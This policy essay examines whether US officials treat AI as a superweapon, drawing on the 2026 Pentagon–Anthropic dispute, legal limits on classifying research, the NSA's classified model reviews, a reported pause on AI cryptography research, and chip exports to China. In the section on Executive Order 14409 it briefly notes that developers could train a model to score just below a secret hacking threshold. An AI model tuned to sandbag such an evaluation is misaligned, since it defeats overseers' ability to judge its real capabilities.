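Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 largely follows this pattern. It tells the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source systems, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). China can use the same open-source systems, so agencies that adopt them cannot expect exclusive access. But the memorandum also directs agencies to protect frontier models and the data centers that run them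 from foreign adversaries, as GovExec reports in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). A government that believed AI was a superweapon would want to keep its models secret, but so would one that wanted to protect an important industry from theft.

Private spending does not give the government control, however, and a government that believed AI was a superweapon would need control far more than money. Investors pay for data centers because they expect customers, so they will not pay to keep a model away from those customers. They also have less reason than the state to pay for protection against a foreign intelligence service, since the country would suffer most of the harm if a rival stole a superweapon. Even with private funding, such a government would want to decide who may use the most capable models, have first claim on chips and electricity in an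 emergency, and be able to take over a company at short notice.

The Manhattan Project shows that a government can use private companies and keep control. DuPont built the plutonium reactors and Union Carbide ran one of the uranium plants, both under contract to the Army, which owned the plants and their output. The Commission's proposal would have moved partway toward that arrangement by making the government a major buyer with priority access to supplies.

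Most of this control would cost very little compared with $740 billion, so private wealth cannot explain why a government that believed AI was a superweapon would do without it. The government has used some of this control, for example when it ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals. It may also have secret plans to take over AI companies in a crisis, and outsiders would probably not know. But the bodies it has publicly created to deal with advanced AI are a research program that buys the companies' products and a task force that asks them to report accidents.

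## Why the United States has not classified frontier AI research

Classifying AI research would give the government much of the control it lacks, for far less money than a new Manhattan Project. Only people with a security clearance could see the research, and prosecutors could charge anyone who leaked it. As far as the public record shows, Washington has not classified any of the research that AI companies do at their own expense. The absence of classification would be good evidence that officials do not expect a superweapon only if they had the power to classify this research.

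### What existing law would allow

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, is the basis for most classification. It covers information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order would not apply to a better training method that Google invented with its own money, however dangerous the method was. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

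The government can get around the first limit by paying for the work. The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It can therefore commission secret work from Anthropic, but this does not let it classify what the company discovers for itself.

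The Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule covers private research, but only on nuclear subjects. A warhead design produced by an AI model might count as restricted data, but the method used to train the model would not. To extend the rule to AI research, Congress would have to amend the Act or pass a similar one for AI.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep an invention secret if a defense agency thinks publishing it would harm national security. About 6,000 orders were in force in the early 2020s, and in a typical year the office imposes only a few dozen new ones on private inventors. The process begins with a patent application, so a company can avoid it by keeping its method a trade secret instead of applying.

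Under U.S. export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Officials could use these controls to keep a training method from a company's foreign employees while its American employees continued to work with it. But the controls generally exempt published information, so they are a poor way to stop publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the unpublished weights of the most powerful models under export control, and in May the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule.

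The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones, allocate scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense and that it gives no clear power to restrict what a company publishes. The Act also forbids hoarding scarce materials, but model weights are hardly scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. President Biden relied on the Act in his 2023 order on AI, and nobody challenged that order in court before Trump revoked it.

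Mark and Scher conclude that no existing law would support classifying AI research or licensing AI models. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and whether to restrict AI in these ways would certainly be such a question.

### The policy on open research

President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 in 1985, when officials feared that the Soviet Union was exploiting American university research. The directive states that fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the directive calls for classification rather than a vaguer restriction.

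The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and distinguishes it from proprietary research. It therefore protects a university laboratory with a federal grant much more than it protects OpenAI. It is also only presidential policy, so a president who believed AI was a superweapon could replace it by signing a new directive.

### What the Constitution would allow

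The First Amendment is harder to get around. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, but lost in the Supreme Court. To get this kind of order, the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

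In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge that it had met this standard, and the judge barred *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. No higher court ruled on whether private research can be born secret.

Mark and Scher think the government would have a harder time winning such a case over AI. It had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. When they wrote in September 2025, nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and no precedent clearly allowed a prior restraint based on a speculative risk.

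*Bernstein v. United States* concerned encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote a program called Snuffle, and the State Department's export rules required him to get a license before publishing it. A district court held in 1996 that his source code was speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it did. The 1999 decision therefore does not bind other courts.

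Mark and Scher infer from *Bernstein* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable code, but not model weights, which only instruct a machine. If they are right, Congress could restrict the release of a finished model more easily than it could restrict a paper explaining how to build one.

Mark and Scher also think courts would be more likely to uphold a licensing law, which would require a company to get approval before training or releasing a powerful model, than research classification. Courts accept some licensing of speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify a refusal. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring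 proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the government could likewise defend AI licensing by pointing to future harms.

These First Amendment limits matter most when someone wants to publish. They would be much less of an obstacle with a company that already keeps its methods secret, because it could agree to government secrecy in a contract. The First Amendment therefore better explains why the government hasn't stopped professors from publishing than why it has no such agreement with the leading companies.

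### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how far the government would go to make an AI company obey. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the court in California, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

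On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The second threat treated Anthropic as too important to do without, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as too dangerous to use.

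Anthropic refused, and Hegseth excluded it. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic estimated that these measures would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026.

The Pentagon had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and its lawyers argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon official handling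 the negotiations, Emil Michael, had written to Anthropic that "we are very close here." Lin's ruling still lets the Pentagon end its contracts with Anthropic and choose other suppliers.

On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation under the other law. The majority reasoned that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It also held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the risks. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s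 Case Next?*, judged that the full court would probably agree to rehear it. Until it does, the Pentagon may exclude Claude. In September, the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

One would not expect officials to treat the maker of a superweapon this way. Michael called Anthropic "hostile" in the memo that justified the designation. If he and Hegseth had also thought Claude could defeat any rival, they would have been depriving their own forces of it and leaving it with a company they did not trust. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but also that he had many other vendors to choose from.

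Officials who believed AI was a superweapon might still drop one supplier if others were nearly as good, especially if they wanted to warn the rest against claiming a veto over military operations. The government also became more accommodating when Anthropic had something unusual to offer. In April the company announced Mythos, a new model it was providing for cyber defense, and White House officials met its chief executive to discuss working together. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under the second law was in force at the time.

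Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the Act can force an AI company to change its terms. But the Washington ruling gives the Pentagon another way to pressure companies. Anthropic argues that they now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Seventeen former officials supported a rehearing and warned that the decision threatens all defense contractors (Vincent 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*).

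### Four explanations

#### Officials do not expect a superweapon

If this is right, we would expect officials to treat AI companies as replaceable suppliers and have little interest in new secrecy laws. Hegseth's remark about other vendors and Trump's June memorandum telling agencies to adapt commercial and open-source systems both fit that prediction. The 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's two most capable models fits it less well, though officials could want to keep a dangerous hacking tool from foreigners without thinking that it would let its owner dominate the world.

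#### Officials lack the authority

US officials lack a clear power to classify private AI research against a company's will. If they wanted to do so, they would probably ask Congress for that power, and there is no public sign that the administration has. In December 2025 Trump told his advisers to draft a federal AI law, but its main purpose was to override state regulation.

We would also expect officials in this position to use their existing powers as far as they can. The administration was willing to take legal risks against Anthropic, using a procedure that the Pentagon's instructions describe as protection against foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. It has not publicly made a similar attempt to keep AI research secret. Legal limits are therefore a much better explanation for the lack of a classification order than for the lack of any request for the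 power to issue one.

#### Classification would slow the country down

If frontier AI research were classified, companies would lose many of their foreign researchers, because security clearances normally go only to citizens. They could not sell a classified model to ordinary customers, and investors would have less reason to fund the next one. Government control could also interrupt the commercial progress that Leicht described. He points out that China is quickly catching up with many American military technologies, while the United States still seems to be ahead in AI, which it has left to the market. He also notes that Trump's allies in the technology industry oppose both government intervention and the spending it would require.

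Someone who believes AI is a superweapon could find this argument convincing, depending on how much the rival learns from American research. Suppose that without secrecy the United States would build the weapon in 24 months and its rival in 30, and that secrecy would delay the American project to 30 months. If the rival relies heavily on American methods, secrecy might delay it to 42 months, doubling the American lead from six months to 12. If the rival relies on them only a little and would finish in 32 months, the lead would shrink to two.

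Officials who reason this way would probably avoid disrupting AI companies and prefer narrow restrictions. The administration's reluctance to regulate fits this, but its treatment of Anthropic doesn't. The order about foreign nationals ended up disrupting every customer, and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors threatened billions in sales. Both measures targeted one company, so they may reflect officials' relations with Anthropic more than their plans for the industry.

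#### It is too early

Officials who expect to need classification later should be preparing for it now, by clearing key staff, watching what new models can do and drafting laws. The government has done some of this. It has cleared Anthropic to do secret work, Congress has ordered the Pentagon to study AGI, and agencies have instructions to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. But officials worried only about hackers and ordinary spies would take most of these steps too. A draft secrecy law, or a published test for when a model becomes too dangerous to discuss openly, would be better evidence that officials expect to classify research, but neither has appeared. Drafts may exist in secret, because presidents have kept unpublished emergency orders ready since the 1950s.

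American governments often wait for a disaster before they act. Mark and Scher give the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But waiting would be risky for anyone who thought a superweapon was two years away. According to Mark and Scher, reviews and public comment for a single major rule could take between seven months and a year, unless Congress or a national security exemption shortened them. That process could begin only after Congress had passed a law.

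## Secret model reviews and the 2026 pause on cryptography research

Officials have a classified test for deciding when an AI model has become dangerous, and it covers only hacking ability. Several news organizations reported that in the fall of 2026, officials also asked three AI companies to stop cryptography research. The officials did most of this out of public view, so their main purpose can't have been to impress voters or foreign governments.

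### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026, after the White House abandoned an earlier draft in May. The order opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through burdensome regulation, then gives a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's communications.

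The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it. Developers can volunteer a model for assessment. If it is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorize any mandatory license or advance approval for developing or releasing a model.

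The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares this treatment of AI to that of sensors and lasers, which have both civilian and military uses. It warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part or if officials define the covered models too narrowly. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to show major new models to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, before releasing them. But the order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models were covered and made the standard for that decision secret.

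Officials could have ordinary reasons to classify the benchmarks. Publishing a hacking test would show foreign intelligence services which attacks the NSA takes seriously, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Officials would not want community banks to have these models if they believed that owning one would let someone defeat any rival.

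Officials who still expected later models to be that powerful would want to measure more than hacking. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI that can design weapons and improve itself, and the order does not call for the NSA to test for either.

### A voluntary framework that may work like a license

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework for these reviews on time. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but officials also withheld the framework itself, which is not. That looks more like a wish to avoid argument than a fear of spies. Lawmakers were already attacking the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026,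 *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*).

The framework was still unpublished in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

There is a good argument for that label, even though the order disclaims it. A company cannot tell whether its model crosses a secret threshold unless it asks the NSA. Releasing the model against the agency's wishes would then be very risky, because the government has already forced Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills and excluded Anthropic from military work. But no law requires a developer to ask. If a small company released a powerful model without asking, officials would need some other legal power to stop it.

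The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It recommends that federally funded research centers assess the models and that the agencies keep the final decision. The lack of an outside check also makes it harder to infer what officials believe, because outsiders could not tell a cautious reviewer from a careless one.

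*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back" several of them. The article does not identify the models, give dates or state what legal power the government used. The companies may have agreed to hold the models back, which would not be licensing in the usual sense.

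If the report is right, these rejections are better evidence than anything in the order that officials believe AI is a superweapon. Holding back a finished model reduces its developer's sales and some of the country's commercial lead, which Trump says he wants to protect. But a government might reject a model because it was too good at hacking, it leaked dangerous information or its developer had left it open to theft, and none of these reasons requires a belief that AI is a superweapon. VandeHei finds it unclear why officials keep the practice quiet. They may just be embarrassed, after promising not to regulate AI heavily.

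VandeHei also thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly helped persuade Trump to put Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. He says the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to test the best models and handle an encryption emergency. If so, Trump may have chosen an intelligence chief because the intelligence agencies had the expertise, and the choice would be weak evidence about whether he regards AI as a weapon.

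### How cryptography research stopped

Cryptography is the mathematics of keeping messages secret. It protects bank logins, software updates and military communications, so a way to break it would be valuable to almost any government.

Private talks between the companies and the administration began in the summer of 2026, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and an AI testing office in the Commerce Department that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

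Anthropic and OpenAI have since confirmed part of this in a joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026). They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly reported these to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not mention a pause.

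The evidence for the pause comes from anonymous sources. Two of them told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One said Anthropic had been waiting since October. Google's work nearly stopped in November. Reuters gave no date for OpenAI, but according to *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (Constantin, 2026), The Information had reported on November 30 that the company was keeping its AI away from such mathematics.

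Other reports differ in some details. The New York Times dated the request only to "recent weeks" and reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). VandeHei could not tell whether all the companies had complied. Three news organizations reported that the NSA made the request, but they may have spoken to some of the same people.

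On November 30 Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical, and the company says the work is unrelated to the weaknesses it reported privately. Whatever the NSA had asked for, Anthropic was still publishing some cryptography research.

On December 2, the NSA publicly told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist future quantum computers. It also revealed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use. In a separate statement, the NSA and two other federal offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Eight technology companies backed the advice that night. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed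 discovery, according to a report quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

The mixture of urgency and reassurance confused people. Experts said they had seen no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. By the weekend a US official was saying that nobody needed to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

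In their December 5 statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They were adding safeguards to stop both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. They had also brought forward the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027. Replacing it early is expensive, which makes it better evidence that they believe in the threat than the statement itself.

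The next day Reuters reported that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on this kind of research. People in the AI industry might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography work, and the NSA might see any significant findings first. Commercial users would also find it harder to search for weaknesses with AI. The NSA had shown its proposals to the companies, but Reuters could not establish whether the restrictions would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

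The government has no clear power to classify private research, so it would probably need the companies to accept such rules by contract. One of the sources told Reuters that even then, some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work.

### Fission in 1940, and the NSA before AI

Breit's committee of physicists, which began reviewing fission papers in 1940, also had no legal power and dealt with a single subject. But it only delayed publication while the physicists continued their experiments, whereas the NSA reportedly stopped the research itself.

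The two restrictions also began with different people. American physicists became alarmed about fission well before most of their government did, so their silence showed what they feared. The 2026 request came from the NSA, and AI researchers and cryptographers have complained about it, according to Geo News. The pause is therefore better evidence of what officials believe than the fission censorship.

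Flerov inferred from the missing fission papers that foreign governments were hiding something. Nobody needs to infer this about cryptography, because the NSA announced that there was something to find. It could hardly have persuaded thousands of organizations to replace their encryption without giving a reason. The companies may be refusing to say when they made the discoveries so that rivals can't estimate how much work such a discovery takes.

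The NSA was trying to control cryptography long before the current concern about AI. In the 1970s, while designing a cipher that became a federal standard, IBM researchers discovered a powerful general method of attacking ciphers. They kept it secret after talking to the NSA, and academics did not publish it until around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained in 1994 that disclosing the method would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

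The agency had less success with universities. In 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer warned an engineering society that presenting cryptography papers at an international meeting might violate arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford presented his group's work anyway. In 1978 the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, but lifted it within months after protests. Some academics later agreed to send the NSA their papers before publication, though they remained free to ignore its advice.

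By the 1990s the government was more worried about encryption products. Export rules treated strong encryption software as a munition, which is why Bernstein needed a license to publish his program. The Clinton administration also promoted the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while the government kept copies of the keys. Hardly anyone wanted it. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the export rules.

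### Can anyone keep mathematics secret?

Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that the NSA's plan would fail because foreign AI companies could do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited a similar argument by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The fact that they cited her suggests they had doubts about slowing this research.

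History only partly supports this argument. IBM and the NSA kept their method from the public for about 15 years. In the early 1970s, British government codebreakers invented public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. American academics reinvented and published it within a few years. A monopoly over a mathematical idea can last long enough to be useful, especially when few other people are looking for it.

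AI probably shortens that time, because a rival with a capable model can search for weaknesses without first training a generation of mathematicians. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, Chinese researchers could make the same discoveries about three months after the Americans, too soon for secrecy to protect everyone until they had replaced their encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI may need until June 2027 to replace theirs, and the federal government's deadline is 2030 (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

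Pausing the research leaves Chinese laboratories less to steal, though it does not slow their own work. Intelligence officials feared that China would take the companies' work and use it to make its own progress, according to VandeHei. The pause makes sense if officials thought theft was more likely than independent discovery. But it also means that American defenders learn less about which systems are weak. One source told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

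### What the NSA's conduct suggests about belief

If the officials behind the pause believed that AI in general was a superweapon, they chose a very narrow response. A believer would want to control research on weapons design and on AI that improves itself, and would worry about companies selling their best models around the world. The reported request covered one branch of mathematics. It also stopped the work at first, whereas someone racing to own a superweapon would be more likely to move the work behind a fence and speed it up. (The small team that the NSA reportedly wanted might eventually do this for cryptography.)

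A believer could reply that codebreaking is the right place to start because hacking may be the quickest route to dominance, as Aschenbrenner suggests. Broken encryption would help, but it would not be enough by itself. The Allies read many German ciphers during the Second World War and still needed years of fighting to win. A country that learns its codes are weak can change them, as the NSA is now urging Americans to do, and its nuclear weapons would still work in the meantime.

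The pause fits better with a belief that this one ability is like a weapon. Officials who believed that would want to limit who sees the findings, keep them from China, and warn the owners of vulnerable systems without explaining how to attack them. Sam Altman described it this way on a podcast that aired on December 6. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government has a strong interest in it, and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when.

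Altman has a reason to call the pause an exception, since officials who accept this have less justification for controlling the rest of OpenAI's research. But he was also conceding that the government could direct some of his company's work, which chief executives are usually reluctant to do. His remarks are the closest thing to public confirmation that the NSA is directing the pause.

The NSA may also want to protect its own intelligence gathering. Part of its job is reading other people's messages, and seeing new weaknesses first would let it use them before anyone else knew about them. It made similar requests for decades when nobody was talking about AGI. The agency would very probably have asked for secrecy whatever it believed about AI once it heard that a company might soon be able to break widely used encryption, so the request is almost no evidence that it believes AI is a superweapon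 (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

The public warning is harder to explain this way, because an agency that wanted only to exploit the weaknesses would have kept quiet. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare". But the agency gave up less than it might seem, because if it learns how to break the older encryption, it can still read any messages it has already stored. It is also responsible for protecting the government's communications, and it could not count on several competing companies to keep the secret forever.

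Institutional self-interest and concern about a single dangerous ability probably both contributed to the pause, and together they explain it without any belief in a general superweapon. That assessment could change if the reported rejections of unreleased models turned out to have been for reasons unrelated to hacking, or if the proposed clearances were extended to research on self-improving AI, where the NSA has no long-standing work to protect.

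## US chip sales to China

Companies need tens of thousands of specialized chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for millions of users. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the best ones. In Aschenbrenner's account, a country's supply of chips would limit how many automated researchers it could use to develop weapons. Since 2025 the United States has licensed chip sales to China, which a government would be very unlikely to do if it expected its main rival to use the chips this way.

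Some of the officials who licensed uranium exports to the Soviet Union in 1943 may not have known about the bomb project. Similar ignorance can't explain the chip sales to China, because President Trump announced the most important ones himself.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration requires licenses for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China | Tighter |
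| October 2023 | It covers slower chips too, and Chinese-owned companies in other countries | Tighter |
| December 2024 | It adds the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | It issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports worldwide | Tighter, but never enforced |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July and August 2025 | It agrees to license the H20, in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Looser |
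| December 2025 | Trump says he will allow sales of the much faster H200, with 25 percent going to the government | Looser |
| January 2026 | A new rule sets the terms for the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Another rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

### The reasons for the first controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), which administers the controls, said in October 2022 that advanced chips and supercomputers could contribute to weapons of mass destruction, military modernization and human rights abuses. It also cited China's rapid progress in supercomputing and the use of AI to analyze data, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). These are good reasons to keep chips from a rival's military even if AI is only a useful military technology and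 not a superweapon.

US chip controls applied to civilian buyers in China as well as military ones. Officials may have feared what China's whole AI industry could build, or they may simply have doubted that they could tell military buyers from civilian ones.

### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to fall just below the 2023 export limits. When the Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. Three months later officials promised to grant export licenses, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China. The deal raised little money, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20.

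The H200 was a much larger concession than the H20. Export rules measure chips by total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. The H200's total is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the main limit in the 2023 rule. Trump kept Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of the deal.

Before January 2026, US officials reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review. Sellers must certify that the exports will not delay chip deliveries to American customers. For each product, they may ship China at most half as many units as they have shipped for use in the United States. Buyers must screen their own customers and may not use the chips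 for military purposes. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

A Taiwanese company makes the chips, which must pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. The government can then collect its 25 percent as an import tariff, which avoids the Constitution's ban on taxing exports.

The bureau wrote that these conditions would keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a sensible aim for a government that wants to stay ahead in an important industry. But a lead in computing might not be enough if the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the other, because a rival with half as many chips might still build it first through better methods or luck.

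### What China received

The US government approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The licenses are thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That would be up to a million chips in total.

Deliveries of licensed H200 chips to China were still negligible in July (Li, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped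 shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

Washington had offered China far more chips than Beijing was willing to let in, so the small deliveries are not evidence of American caution. The offer is a better guide to what American officials believe.

As of early December 2026, companies can still apply to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia has no plans to ship more. It sells China a weaker graphics card, the RTX PRO 5500, which complies with the export limits. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of these cards, but Nvidia may supply only 5 to 10 percent of them, according to *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026).

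### The November rule

For four years Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires a license to supply any data center that provides them with more computing power than about 760 H200s, which is far too few to train a frontier model. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Officials see a high risk that chips sent to those countries will be diverted to China.

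An official who believed AI was a superweapon would want this rule, but would probably have wanted it years earlier. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule came amid a scandal over smuggled chips and predictions that Congress would investigate the administration. These circumstances are a simpler explanation for its timing.

The Commerce Department published the rule but did not write it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen another such case, though it would be hard to check whether this was the first. The departments evidently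 disagreed about how strict to be, or at least about who should decide.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export controls on model weights. Those controls had never been enforced, so abolishing them changed little. Still, anyone who thought a stolen model could give China a superweapon would probably have kept them.

### Enforcement

The Bureau of Industry and Security has fewer than 600 employees and had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal 2025. That year it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration asked for a budget increase of more than 50 percent for 2026, and Congress approved a smaller one. A 25 percent government share of one quarter's H200 sales would be about $600 million, enough to fund the bureau at its 2025 budget for three years.

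The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The wide range reflects how little outsiders know about the trade.

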